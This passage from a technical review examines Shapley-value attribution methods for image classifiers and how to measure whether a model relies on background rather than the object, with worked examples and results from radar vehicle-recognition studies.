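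For the Swin transformer, the other methods gave a lot of credit to the background, while ShapBPT's maps concentrated on the object. Rashid and colleagues regard the other maps as confused, but nobody knows how much this network relies on the background, so the more scattered maps could be partly right. The overlap measures can't show whether they are, because they count all credit on the background as an error. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that the mask may differ from what a network has learned, but argue that the comparison is fair because all methods face the same conditions. The measures still favour a method that tends to miss background cues.

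The artificial scorer's output is the fraction of the object's pixels that are visible, so the correct map is known and has all of its credit on the object. ShapBPT came closer to this map than rectangles did with the same budget, which shows that it can outline an object efficiently when the background has no effect. None of the seven experiments used a model with a known dependence on the background.

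Twenty graduate students also ranked four maps for each of four photos by how well the maps helped explain the prediction. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the rankings, Grad-CAM (a common gradient-based map) in 33%, LIME in 10% and rectangles in 6%. ShapBPT's lead over rectangles was highly significant, but its leads over Grad-CAM (p = 0.079) and LIME (p = 0.092) were not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

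### Trees based on the classifier's responses

Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) object in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* that grids and SLIC can combine unrelated things. They want a tree in which a large region counts as "dog" whenever a smaller region inside it does. O-Shap first divides the image along detected edges. It then uses the classifier to score each region with the rest of the image masked, and merges neighbours with similar scores.

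Zhou and colleagues prove that the resulting tree has the desired property, but they assume that a merged region's score is the average of its parts' scores. A neural network might violate this assumption, for example by giving each half of a face a low score and the whole face a high one.

Merging by score also makes background reliance harder to measure. If a wolf's head and the snow beside it each raise the "wolf" score by the same amount, O-Shap tends to put them in one region. Clustering a network's activations can also combine an object with a shortcut.

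On photos from 50 ImageNet classes, O-Shap's maps overlapped the object masks more than standard SHAP's did (0.34 against 0.28), but standard SHAP scored higher on a measure based on boxes around the objects (0.61 against 0.47). In brain scans, O-Shap's map concentrated on the tumour, while SHAP's was spread over the brain. Zhou and colleagues treat this as an advantage of O-Shap, but they did not test whether the network used the rest of the brain.

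### MorphoSHAP

MorphoSHAP uses shapes as players. Prabhakaran and colleagues find them with the Tree of Shapes, an algorithm that applies every brightness threshold to the image. At each threshold, the algorithm fills the holes in every connected dark or bright area, and each filled area is a shape. Any two shapes are either separate or nested, like a letter inside a street sign. To limit the number of shapes, MorphoSHAP drops any that overlap by more than half with those already chosen.

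KernelSHAP then estimates the value of each shape from 1,024 coalitions, using mid-grey as the baseline. MorphoSHAP also labels the shapes by size and form. The labels include "circle", "triangle", "rectangle" and "elongated", which applies to shapes more than 2.5 times as long as they are wide. A small program turns the highest values into a sentence saying, for example, that a large elongated structure and a small circular structure support the prediction.

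The labels mean the same thing in every image, so an analyst can add up the results for a whole class. For example, the most important shape was "complex" in 80% of 50 satellite images of residential areas. But a label does not show whether a shape belongs to the object, since a small rectangle could be a street sign or a copyright notice.

#### Pixels that are never hidden

MorphoSHAP can't assign credit to pixels outside the chosen shapes, because those pixels stay visible in every masked image. Suppose a photo shows a boat on a calm sea, and the sea belongs to no shape. The "boat" logit is 0 for a completely grey image, 3 when only the sea is visible and 5 for the full photo. MorphoSHAP starts from 3 and assigns the remaining 2 to the boat. The background share is therefore 0%, even though the sea alone raises the logit from 0 to 3.

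An analyst can detect this by running the classifier on two more images, one with all the shapes hidden and one entirely grey. A large difference between their scores means that the pixels outside the shapes matter. MorphoSHAP's text output can't replace this check, because the program prints that the "background context" mainly supports the prediction whenever no type of shape has a positive total, without measuring the background's effect.

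Nested shapes create a related problem. A pixel stays visible if any shape containing it is in the coalition, so hiding a small caption has no effect while a larger shape around it is visible. The caption can receive credit only in coalitions without the larger shape. Prabhakaran and colleagues add that the method may work less well for classifiers that rely on fine texture. This seriously limits its use for detecting background reliance, since grass, gravel and rippled water are mostly texture.

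#### Results

The table adds three methods to the earlier comparison of SLIC and Otsu regions. All scores are averages over the same three networks.

| Method | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet deletion | Waterbirds insertion | Waterbirds deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP on SLIC regions | 0.736 | 0.223 | 0.890 | 0.337 |
| KernelSHAP on Otsu regions | 0.553 | 0.406 | 0.684 | 0.591 |
| Owen values on rectangles | 0.847 | 0.280 | 0.889 | 0.280 |
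| ShapBPT | 0.792 | 0.175 | 0.907 | 0.292 |
| MorphoSHAP | 0.876 | 0.126 | 0.889 | 0.257 |

MorphoSHAP has the best scores on ImageNet and the best deletion score on Waterbirds, where ShapBPT has the best insertion score. Rectangles score higher than ShapBPT on ImageNet insertion in the published averages, but a simple average of the results for the three networks gives 0.794 for rectangles and 0.800 for ShapBPT. The published averages therefore probably give more weight to ResNet-50, where rectangles did better. MorphoSHAP still leads with equal weights, at 0.873.

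A more serious problem is that MorphoSHAP's curves add or remove whole shapes, while the curves for the other methods use pixels or their own regions. For example, a photo might have ten shapes, the first of which covers 60% of the image and raises the class probability from 0 to 0.9. If each shape counts as one step, the insertion score is about 0.86. If the horizontal axis measures visible area and the probability rises steadily as the first shape appears, the same ranking scores 0.63. If the pixels outside the shapes stay visible, as they do in the Shapley calculation, the insertion curve also starts with part of the photo already showing. MorphoSHAP's lead may therefore come partly from the way its scores are calculated.

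MorphoSHAP takes 0.13 seconds per ImageNet photo, compared with 0.29 for ShapBPT and 0.82 for KernelSHAP on SLIC regions. Its insertion score rose only from 0.871 with 32 coalitions to 0.875 with 128 or more. Either there were so few shapes that a small sample of coalitions was enough, or the score is insensitive to errors in the estimated Shapley values.

#### The user study

Prabhakaran and colleagues showed 43 people 20 ImageNet photos each. For each photo, participants first saw only the area that one method ranked highest and guessed what the object was. The visible area was the same size for all methods. Participants then saw the full photo with its correct label and chose the clearest and most accurate of four maps.

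| Method | Correct guesses | Chosen as best map |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| Rectangles | 81.6% | not given |

Participants were also slightly faster with MorphoSHAP, but the differences in speed were not statistically significant.

The study is of little use for judging how well a method detects background reliance. If a classifier recognises wolves by the snow, a correct map highlights the snow, but participants who see only snow can't guess "wolf". In the second task, participants were told to choose maps that highlighted relevant pixels, and they would tend to look for these on the animal. A correct map could therefore do badly in both tasks when the classifier relies on the background.

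### Regions from segmentation models

Segment Anything (SAM) is a model that outlines things in a photo without needing to identify them. Explain Any Concept (EAC), a 2023 method, uses SAM's masks as players. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (2023), EAC builds a surrogate for each photo, a small model that imitates the classifier with much less computation. It then uses the surrogate to calculate how much each mask contributes. The survey warns that people could misapply the method, for example by explaining a medical image with unrelated concepts such as cats or trains.

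Any error in the surrogate becomes an error in the map. In *Towards Explainable Image Classification*, Hasić (2025) criticises EAC for this and for being slow, as it took 60 seconds per photo in his comparison. His alternative, Any Segment Explanation (ASE), took 1.6 seconds. For each segment, ASE runs the real classifier and adds the rise in the score when only that segment is visible to the fall when only that segment is hidden. On 10,000 ImageNet photos with ResNet-50, ASE had an insertion score of 91.1%, compared with 83.4% for EAC and 64.5% for KernelSHAP. ASE also beat EAC on the three other networks, except for a slightly worse deletion score on MobileNetV2 (6.6% against 6.0%).

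With only two regions, half of ASE's sum equals the Shapley value. With more regions, ASE leaves out the other coalitions, and its values no longer add up to a known total. In the snow example with nine interchangeable patches, each patch scores 2 + 0 and the object scores 4 + 3. The patches together would get 18 of the 25 points, or 72%, but their share of the Shapley values is 38%. ASE may rank segments well, but it is not suitable for calculating a background share.

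#### Background without a mask

SAM's masks can overlap and may leave parts of the photo uncovered. These parts often belong to the background, so the analyst needs to know how the software treats them.

Background pixels that no region covers get no credit, whether they always stay visible or always stay hidden. If they stay visible, their effect is included in the starting score, as with the sea in the boat photo. If they stay hidden, the classifier receives only cut-out objects, and the values add up to the score of that collage instead of the original photo.

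ASE avoids this by combining everything SAM missed into one additional segment, which can receive credit like any other. This segment may contain the sky, the grass and a watermark, so a high value would show that some of the uncovered area matters, but not which part. The analyst could then divide the segment with SLIC.

Overlapping masks also rule out Owen values, which need regions that are either nested or separate. Rashid and colleagues suggest painting SAM's masks onto the image from largest to smallest, so that each pixel belongs to one region, and then merging neighbouring regions into a tree, but they have not yet tested this. They also point out that EAC calculates values only once, for its initial masks, and can't recover a detail that SAM missed.

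#### PixelSHAP

Vision-language models answer questions about images in free text, so there is no class score to measure. Goldshmidt (2025), in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*, replaces it with the similarity between two answers:

v(S) = cos( E(y), E(y_S) )

Here y is the answer for the original image, y_S is the answer when only the objects in S are unmasked, and E turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The players are objects that GroundingDINO detects and SAM outlines. PixelSHAP masks each object by itself and then tests random combinations of objects.

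Goldshmidt tested PixelSHAP by having GPT-4o write questions about everyday photos and name the object each question was about. The table shows how often PixelSHAP ranked that object first. "Adjusted box" means a black box that covers an object but leaves neighbouring objects visible.

| Model | Adjusted box | Exact outline | Full box |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 57.6% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.5% | 59.6% | 58.1% |
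| LLaVA 1.5 | 49.8% | 49.3% | 43.9% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 52.7% | 49.8% | 50.8% |

Always choosing the most central object gave 37.5%, and always choosing the largest gave 22.7%. Goldshmidt attributes the weaker results for exact outlines to silhouettes that the models could still recognise. Full boxes hid parts of neighbouring objects. The percentages also depend on the models, because a model that relied on the wrong object would lower the result even if PixelSHAP explained the model correctly.

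Goldshmidt suggests using PixelSHAP to check that models respond to relevant objects and not to spurious correlations. This works only when the misleading cue is itself a detected object, such as a hand next to a mushroom. PixelSHAP never hides snow, grass or sky unless the detector returns them as objects. The software accepts other segmentation models, so an analyst could use one that assigns every pixel to a region. Even then, the similarity measures only how much the answer changed, so a region that makes the answer worse can rank as high as one that supports it.

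### Similar superpixels

Another way to reduce computation is to keep ordinary superpixels but test fewer combinations of them. CorrSHAP, which Hasić and colleagues developed, turns each superpixel into a list of numbers and measures how similar it is to every other superpixel. For each superpixel, it runs the classifier only on combinations of superpixels whose similarity to it exceeds a threshold.

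| SLIC regions | Insertion, CorrSHAP | Insertion, random sampling | Seconds, CorrSHAP | Seconds, random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.2% | 80.7% | 0.8 | 36.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 54.7% | 55.4% | 0.7 | 13.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | 78.1% | 77.8% | 0.7 | 15.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 76.4% | 76.8% | 0.7 | 18.0 |

CorrSHAP's scores are almost the same as those from ordinary random sampling of Shapley values, and its deletion scores are also similar. It is about 20 to 47 times faster.

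Regions that look alike often carry the same information, as patches of snow do, so CorrSHAP should handle such duplicates well. However, two regions that look different, such as a brown cow and green grass, can also have a strong joint effect. If CorrSHAP never varies them together, it can miss the part of the score that depends on both, which is often what the analyst wants to know.

AA-SHAP (2026), by Hasić, Halilović and Krivić, uses a measure of affinity between superpixels for the same purpose. Zhou and colleagues use the name AA-SHAP for an unrelated method, SHAP with axis-aligned rectangles.

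### What insertion and deletion scores establish

Most of these comparisons rely on insertion and deletion scores. A good score shows that the top-ranked regions affect the classifier, at least with the baseline used in the test. Neither score depends on an object mask, so a map that ranks snow first can do well if the classifier responds to snow. These scores are therefore better suited to detecting background reliance than overlap measures or people's preferences.

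However, insertion and deletion scores depend only on the order of the regions. Suppose one map gives the object 3.5 and the background 1.5, and another gives them 4.9 and 0.1. Both maps rank the object first, so they get the same scores, but the background share is 30% in the first and 2% in the second. A method can therefore have the best scores in a comparison and still give the wrong background share.

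Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. For KernelSHAP on ResNet-50 and ImageNet photos, Prabhakaran and colleagues report an insertion score of 0.749, while Hasić cites 0.645. Rashid and colleagues rescale the classifier's output before calculating the scores, which also changes the results. Even within one paper, the unit that the test adds or removes can change the result, as the example with ten shapes shows.

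An analyst can check a faster method's values by dividing a few photos into 10 to 16 regions, calculating exact Shapley values, and comparing the background shares from both methods on the same regions. If the faster method uses Owen values, the shares should differ somewhat even without any error, because grouping the regions changes the shares.

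## Scoring the importance of object and background

An analyst can lay an object mask over a Shapley map to compute the object share, a single number for how much of the attribution falls on the object. She has to decide how to treat negative values, regions on the object's edge and differences in object size, and each decision can change the result considerably.

### The object share

The analyst sets negative values to zero, spreads each region's value evenly over its pixels, and calculates what fraction of the credit lies inside the mask:

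object share = Σ_i o_i · max(φ_i, 0) / Σ_i max(φ_i, 0)

Here φ_i is the Shapley value of region i, and o_i is the fraction of its pixels inside the mask. The background share is 1 minus the object share.

Suppose a photo of 10,000 pixels shows a bird on a branch. The bird covers 2,000 pixels, and the photo has four regions:

| Region | Pixels | Part on the bird | Shapley value | Credit to object | Credit to background |
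|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head and body | 1,500 | All | +3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Feet and branch | 1,000 | Half | +1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Leaves | 2,500 | None | +0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sky | 5,000 | None | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The object share is 3.5/4.8, or 0.73, and the background share is 0.27. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) calls this kind of fraction relevance mass accuracy, while *AIM* (2025) and other papers call it the energy pointing game score. Researchers have built similar ratios for radar images and traffic signs.

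### Negative values

The sky in the example lowers the "bird" score slightly. The table shows the object share under three ways of treating negative values, for the original photo and for one where the sky's value is −2.0.

| Treatment | Sky at −0.2 | Sky at −2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Set negative values to zero | 3.5/4.8 = 0.73 | 3.5/4.8 = 0.73 |
| Take absolute values | 3.5/5.0 = 0.70 | 3.5/6.8 = 0.51 |
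| Keep the signs | 3.5/4.6 = 0.76 | 3.5/2.8 = 1.25 |

Keeping the signs can produce shares above 1 or below 0, which are hard to interpret. Rashid and colleagues left relevance mass accuracy out of their tests of ShapBPT because it requires non-negative values. Setting negative values to zero keeps the share between 0 and 1 but ignores some background reliance. For example, the share stays at 0.73 even when the sky lowers the logit by 2. Absolute values include this effect but no longer distinguish evidence for the class from evidence against it. An analyst can avoid the problem by reporting the positive share together with the sum of the negative values on each side of the mask.

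The treatments also differ in their sensitivity to random error. In the earlier example of a classifier that ignores the background, errors in 40 background values produced a background share of 17%. Using absolute values would raise the share to about 29%, because negative errors would count too. If the values kept their signs, the errors would mostly cancel out.

### Regions on the object's edge

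Splitting a region's value between object and background by area assumes that every pixel in the region matters equally, but the classifier might respond only to the bird's feet or only to the branch. The object share would be 4.0/4.8, or 0.83, if all the credit for this region went to the bird, and 3.0/4.8, or 0.63, if it all went to the background. The map cannot show which is correct, so it is sensible to report both limits. Smaller regions usually narrow the range, though the summed values can also change with the number of regions.

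### Correcting for the object's size

If credit is spread evenly over the image, the object's share equals the fraction of the image it covers. A share of 0.73 is only slightly above that fraction if the object fills 60% of the image, but far above it if the object fills 20%.

| Object share of 0.73 | Object fills 60% | Object fills 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Share divided by area fraction | 1.2 | 3.6 |
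| Credit per object pixel, relative to a background pixel | 1.8 | 10.8 |
| (Share − area fraction) / (1 − area fraction) | 0.32 | 0.66 |

The measure in the last row is 0 for an even map and 1 for a map with all its credit on the object.

Real attribution maps can be closer to an even spread than their colours make them look. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested six gradient-based methods on eight networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photos with exact object masks. The masks covered 18% of the image on average, so evenly spread attribution would give an average object share of 0.18. The measured average, calculated from absolute values, ranged from 0.27 to 0.60.

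Area is not always the right baseline for Shapley maps, because Shapley values belong to regions, which can differ in size. If the analyst shuffled the four values in the bird photo at random, the object share would average (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4, or 0.375, although the bird covers only 20% of the photo. The shuffled average is close to the area fraction for superpixels of similar size, but it can be very different for colour clusters, where shuffling gives the better baseline.

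Correcting for size makes photos easier to compare, but it can make a shortcut harder to notice. A watermark that covers 1% of the photo and receives 10% of the credit has ten times the average credit per pixel, but it almost disappears when credit is averaged over a large background. The uncorrected background share still includes the full 10%.

### The pointing game and overlap scores

Other scores depend only on which pixels rank highest. In the pointing game, from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), a hit means that the pixel with the highest attribution lies on the object or within 15 pixels of it. The score is the hit rate, averaged over classes.

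The pointing game is easy when objects are large and central. On PASCAL VOC photos, always pointing at the centre scored 69.5%, compared with 85.1% for the best attribution method in the paper. On a harder subset, in which the objects covered less than a quarter of the image and objects of other classes were present, pointing at the centre scored 42.6% and the best method 72.3%.

Intersection over union (IoU) compares the mask G with the set A of highest-ranked pixels:

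IoU = |A ∩ G| / |A ∪ G|

In the bird photo, the top region alone gives an IoU of 1,500/2,000, or 0.75. Adding the feet and branch raises it to 2,000/2,500, or 0.80, and adding the leaves lowers it to 0.40. Because the result depends on the cut-off, Rashid and colleagues use both the maximum and the average IoU over all cut-offs. Arras and colleagues argue that IoU favours maps that cover the whole object, even though a classifier may need only part of it. If a classifier recognises a bird only by its head, and the head covers a quarter of the bird, a perfect map has an object share of 1 but an IoU of 0.25.

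An alternative score, rank accuracy, takes as many top-ranked pixels as the mask contains and calculates the fraction that lie inside it. For the bird, whose mask contains 2,000 pixels, these are the 1,500 pixels of the head and body and 500 of the 1,000 pixels in the next-ranked region. Because all 1,000 have the same value, the score can be anything from 0.75 to 1.00, depending on how the software breaks ties.

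The pointing game, IoU and rank accuracy, like insertion and deletion scores, depend only on how the regions are ranked, so they do not measure how much credit the background receives.

Bounding boxes make high scores even easier to reach. In the tests by Nishankar and colleagues, the boxes covered 59% of the image on average. Grad-CAM had a perfect pointing score on three of the networks, but its object shares with exact masks were only 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55. The two scores differ in two ways, since the pointing game checks a single pixel against a box, while the object share checks the whole map against an exact mask.

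Superpixel maps also complicate the pointing game, because all pixels in the top region tie for first place. If the software counts a hit whenever any of these pixels is on the object, a top region that lies mostly on the background can still score one. In *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), KernelSHAP with 80 superpixels had the best pointing score of all methods for ResNet-50 on ImageNet photos (0.965), but its score for attribution inside the exact mask was only 0.558, compared with 0.719 for the best method. Superpixels that cross the object's edge and random error may explain part of this low score, but the network may also use the background.

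### Grading explanations and grading models

Researchers use the overlap between the attribution map and the object mask to evaluate either explanation methods or classifiers. Some prefer the explanation method that assigns the most credit to the object, which makes sense only if the classifier uses the object. Others prefer the classifier whose maps assign the most credit to the object, which makes sense only if the maps are accurate.

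The object share alone cannot show both whether an attribution map is accurate and whether the classifier relies on the background. A share of 0.5 could come from an accurate map of a classifier that relies heavily on the background, or from a poor map of one that uses only the object. A high share is just as ambiguous, because a method that tends to miss background cues makes every classifier appear to rely mostly on the object.

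Arras and colleagues criticise using localisation scores to grade explanations of ordinary photos. They point out that classifiers have detected a herd of sheep in a hilly landscape that had none. *AIM*, by contrast, treats a high score as evidence that a model bases its decisions on the object. *Where Not to Learn* (2026), which describes a way to train classifiers so that their attribution matches a given mask, is more cautious. Its method raised pointing scores, including under attribution methods other than the main one, but the paper states that such agreement does not prove causal reliance.

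To escape the circularity, researchers need independent evidence about either the classifier or the map. Arras and colleagues obtained it for the classifier with artificial scenes. They rendered 10,000 images, each showing three to ten geometric objects on a uniform grey surface, and had a network answer questions such as what a small cyan sphere is made of. The background contains no information about the answer, so they could treat any credit assigned to the background as an error in the map. Even in these scenes, the correct mask was sometimes unclear, so for questions about how objects relate to one another, they made several masks based on different assumptions about which objects mattered.

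*Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) compared a deep network with a Fisher vector model, an older type of classifier built on statistics of local image features, on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC. It made maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through a model to the pixels, and calculated the ratio of attribution outside the object's bounding box to attribution inside it.

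The two models recognised horses almost equally well (average precision 80.5% for the Fisher model and 81.6% for the network) and were fairly close on boats (70.9% and 77.2%). The network's maps highlighted the boats and horses, but the Fisher model's maps highlighted the water below the boats and the copyright tag in the corner of the horse photos, a watermark that Lapuschkin and colleagues later described. The Fisher model generally had the higher outside-inside ratio, especially for boats and aeroplanes. Its ratio was low for bicycles, cars and motorbikes, which all appear in streets, so the street does not help distinguish them. It was also low for sheep, but the model relied on the texture of the wool rather than the animal's shape. A low background share therefore does not prove that a classifier recognises the object robustly.

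When the researchers removed the copyright tag from a horse photo, the Fisher model's map changed completely, while the network's map hardly changed. This suggests that the maps are accurate for horses. For the other classes, the comparison depends on LRP being about equally accurate for two very different models.

### From single images to a class

The simplest summary for a class is the average object share over its images. An analyst can instead pool the credit across images before computing the share, which may give a different result. Suppose one photo has 9 of its 10 units of positive credit on the object, and another has 0.2 of its 1 unit there. The average share is 0.55, while the pooled share is 9.2/11, or 0.84. Averaging gives each photo equal weight, but the share is unreliable when a photo has little positive credit.

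An average can also hide a rare shortcut. If the object share is 0.8 in 95% of photos and 0.1 in the other 5%, the mean is still 0.77. The analyst should look individually at the photos with the lowest shares. If a cue appears in different places in different photos, averaging the maps pixel by pixel also blurs it over the whole image.

#### Segment Attribution Tables

Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, avoid this blurring by combining attributions by name instead of position. A segmentation model outlines named parts of each photo, such as "eyes", "grass" or "watermark". For each segment, they calculate the average attribution per pixel:

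ā = (sum of the attribution in the segment) / (number of pixels in the segment)

The method sums the attributions within each segment before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative attributions cancel out. The resulting Segment Attribution Table lists these values and ranks the segments. Dividing by the number of pixels in a segment corrects for its size, so a small watermark can rank above a large sky.

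Hinns and Martens average the tables of many photos in two ways. Relative aggregation includes only photos in which the segment appears. Absolute aggregation includes all photos and counts a missing segment as zero. Suppose a watermark appears in 20 of 100 photos and a mane in 90, with relative average attributions of 0.010 and 0.004. Their absolute averages are then 0.0020 and 0.0036. Only relative aggregation ranks the watermark above the mane, so it is better for finding rare shortcuts.

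Hinns and Martens tested the tables on Biased Action Recognition (BAR), a collection of photos of six actions. In the training photos, each action has typical surroundings, such as rock walls for climbing and water for diving. They trained one small network on these photos and another on a mixture that included some less typical photos. For climbing, diving and fishing, the person had more weight in the second network's tables, and rock and water generally had less. The person ranked first in only one of the six tables, so both networks apparently relied strongly on the surroundings.

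In another experiment, they added watermarks to varying fractions of the zebra photos used to train networks that distinguish zebras from horses. The tables clearly showed the watermark's influence once about 15% of the zebra photos had one. Accuracy was a much weaker indicator. Even when 25% of the zebra photos had a watermark, accuracy differed by only 3.6 percentage points between test photos with and without watermarks. In the most extreme case, the difference reached 50 points, because the network labelled every photo with a watermark "zebra" and every other photo "horse".

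This experiment was easier than a search for an unknown shortcut. Every test photo used for the tables had a watermark, so the experiment tested detection of a rare cue only through the training data. Hinns and Martens also told the segmentation model to look for watermarks. The tables work with any attribution map, including SHAP and LIME, but this experiment used LRP, so it is not direct evidence about Shapley maps.

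#### Counterfactual Frequency tables

The Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) tables that Hinns and Martens introduced in 2024 do not use attribution at all. They edit one named segment at a time, by blurring it, changing its colour or replacing it with generated content, and check whether the predicted class changes. An edited image that gets a different class is a counterfactual. For each segment name l, the table counts

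CoF(l) = number of segments named l whose edit changes the predicted class

Hinns and Martens often express this count as a percentage of all counterfactuals, of all images, or of all segments with that name. The choice matters for rare cues. In one test, they put watermarks on 10% of the horse photos used to train a network to distinguish horses from zebras. Removing a watermark changed the prediction in only 1.2% of all training photos, less often than editing trees (5.3%) or grass (4.6%). But removing a watermark that the segmentation model had found changed the prediction 24.5% of the time, the highest rate of any common segment. Banners (23.8%) and rocks (21.7%) came close. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers filled in the watermarks with generated content but blurred most other segments.

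For climbing photos in BAR, rocks accounted for 46.2% of the counterfactuals and trees for 11.7%. The network's accuracy was 99.4% on the training photos but 21.4% on test photos with different surroundings, which supports the finding. For diving, blurring water changed the prediction only twice, probably because blurred water still looks like water. In a third test, Hinns and Martens replaced the water around rowing boats with generated grass. ResNet-50's prediction changed for 68.8% of river segments and 71.5% of sea segments. Some of these changes may have had other causes, since the generator sometimes altered people's faces or added text.

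CoF tables provide more direct evidence than attribution because they record what the classifier does when a segment changes. But they miss any effect too small to change the predicted class. If editing the snow lowers the probability of "wolf" from 0.99 to 0.60, the count stays at zero. They can also miss duplicated cues, such as separate patches of snow.

### Object masks and their errors

Some image collections include masks. ImageNet-S, for example, has them for a selection of ImageNet photos, and PASCAL VOC has them for 2,913 photos. For other photos, an analyst can draw masks by hand or use a segmentation model. Some segmentation models can find only what is on a fixed list of names. DETR, which Hinns and Martens used for many of their CoF tables, has a list of 133 names that does not include "watermark". Models that accept any name are more flexible, but the one Hinns and Martens tried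 made more mistakes.

A mask that is slightly too small moves credit from the object to the background. If the object is a square 100 pixels wide and the mask misses a 3-pixel rim, it loses about 12% of the object's area. If the credit is spread evenly over the object, a true object share of 0.80 would then be measured as 0.71. The loss is larger if the credit is concentrated at the edge. Hinns and Martens found that their attribution maps often highlighted segment edges and that their masks tended to be too small, so in one experiment they expanded the masks by two pixels. A mask that is too large has the opposite effect, which can hide background reliance.

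Missing and misnamed objects cause bigger errors. If a photo shows two horses and the mask covers only one, the score counts all the credit on the other horse as background. DETR often labels zebras as horses, which makes the results for named segments misleading even when the outlines are correct. Hinns and Martens use the label "unrecognised" in their CoF tables so that parts DETR does not recognise can still appear in the results.

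The mask must also be resized and cropped in the same way as the photo. *Playing the Network Backward* crops both to the same central square and excludes objects entirely outside it. To check how much an object's share depends on its exact outline, an analyst can shrink and expand the mask by a few pixels and recalculate the share. This check does not reveal missing or mislabeled objects, so the analyst also has to look at the masks, starting with the photos with the highest background shares.

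## Studies of radar and traffic-sign classifiers

A background share is easier to judge when the object's outline comes from an independent source and researchers know how the background relates to the class. Radar images of vehicles and rendered traffic signs nearly meet both conditions. The radar masks come from 3D models of the vehicles, and several research groups have documented the link between background and class. The researchers generated all the traffic-sign images themselves, so they could decide whether the background would give a clue to the class.

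### Vehicles in radar images

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) produces images of the ground from radio echoes. The usual dataset for testing vehicle recognition in these images is MSTAR, a collection from the 1990s with ten classes of military vehicles, such as tanks, personnel carriers and a bulldozer. Each image shows one vehicle in the middle of flat grassland. The vehicle looks bright because it returns strong echoes, and it casts a dark shadow where it blocks the radar beam. Researchers call the rest of the image "clutter".

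In MSTAR, the background clutter predicts the vehicle's class because images of one class often come from one place, and the height, density and water content of the grass there affect its echoes. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained and tested a network on images with the vehicle blacked out. The network reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Shapley values can help measure how much a network uses the background when the vehicle is also visible.

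### Exact values for three regions

In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) treated the vehicle, shadow and clutter as three players and used the logit of the true class as the score. Three players form only eight coalitions, so running the network eight times per image gives exact Shapley values.

The following invented logits show the calculation for clutter:

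| Other visible regions | Clutter hidden | Clutter visible | Clutter adds | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Vehicle | 4 | 11 | 7 | 1/6 |
| Shadow | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1/6 |
| Vehicle and shadow | 6 | 15 | 9 | 1/3 |

The weighted averages are 5.8 for clutter (the fourth column), 6.8 for the vehicle and 2.3 for the shadow. Clutter's share of the total of 15 is 39%.

The masks come from SARbake, a collection of outlines calculated from 3D vehicle models and the radar's viewing direction. Li and colleagues note that some outlines do not match the images exactly, which can move credit from one region to another.

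#### The fill

Filling hidden regions with black would barely change the shadow, which is already dark, so the shadow would get almost no credit. Li and colleagues therefore filled hidden regions with random noise, which they chose to differ from all three regions. The noise consisted of the absolute values of draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and spread 0.1.

The noise may still be about as bright as some clutter. If 0.1 is the standard deviation, the noise has an average brightness of 0.08. The average clutter brightness in the training images ranges from 0.084 for the ZSU-234, an anti-aircraft vehicle, to 0.215 for the BTR-70, a personnel carrier. Replacing the clutter with this noise would then hardly change the brightness of a ZSU-234 image but would darken a BTR-70 image a lot. Li and colleagues found that several networks relied on clutter most for classes where it was bright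 compared with the vehicle. The choice of fill could explain part of this pattern.

#### The ratio

The total score to be divided, v(N) − v(∅), differs between networks and classes, so Li and colleagues report each region's value as a fraction:

ratio of region i = φ_i / Σ_j |φ_j|

The numerator keeps its sign, and the denominator is the sum of the absolute values. If all three values are positive, the ratios are shares that add up to 1. If the values are 6 for clutter, 3 for the shadow and −1 for the vehicle, the ratios are 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1.

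The published percentages match the ratios of the average Shapley values, so positive and negative values from different images can cancel out before the division. This matters for A-ConvNet, a small network designed for radar images, because the vehicle's average value was negative in the four classes with the weakest contrast between vehicle and clutter. In these classes, revealing the vehicle lowered the score for the correct class on average. Li and colleagues conclude that the network learned the wrong features for these classes, but the fill is another possible explanation. Replacing a bright vehicle with dim noise produces the low contrast typical of these classes, so the fill itself may raise their scores.

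### Results for eight networks

Li and colleagues tested three networks from radar research (A-ConvNet, AM-CNN and MVGGNet) and five general image networks. They trained the networks on images taken at 17° to the horizontal and tested them on images taken at 15°. Because accuracy on this test is close to its limit, they focused on how the networks recognised vehicles during training. The shares are averages over five repetitions.

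| Network | Clutter | Vehicle | Shadow | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 27.1% | 53.2% | 19.7% | 97.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 31.0% | 40.8% | 28.2% | 92.8% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 33.3% | 38.2% | 28.6% | 93.1% |
| MVGGNet | 34.2% | 33.0% | 32.8% | 95.8% |
| A-ConvNet | 35.9% | 44.5% | 19.6% | 95.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 37.8% | 36.5% | 25.7% | 98.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 39.4% | 34.5% | 26.1% | 95.8% |
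| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 49.7% | 27.4% | 23.0% | 98.2% |

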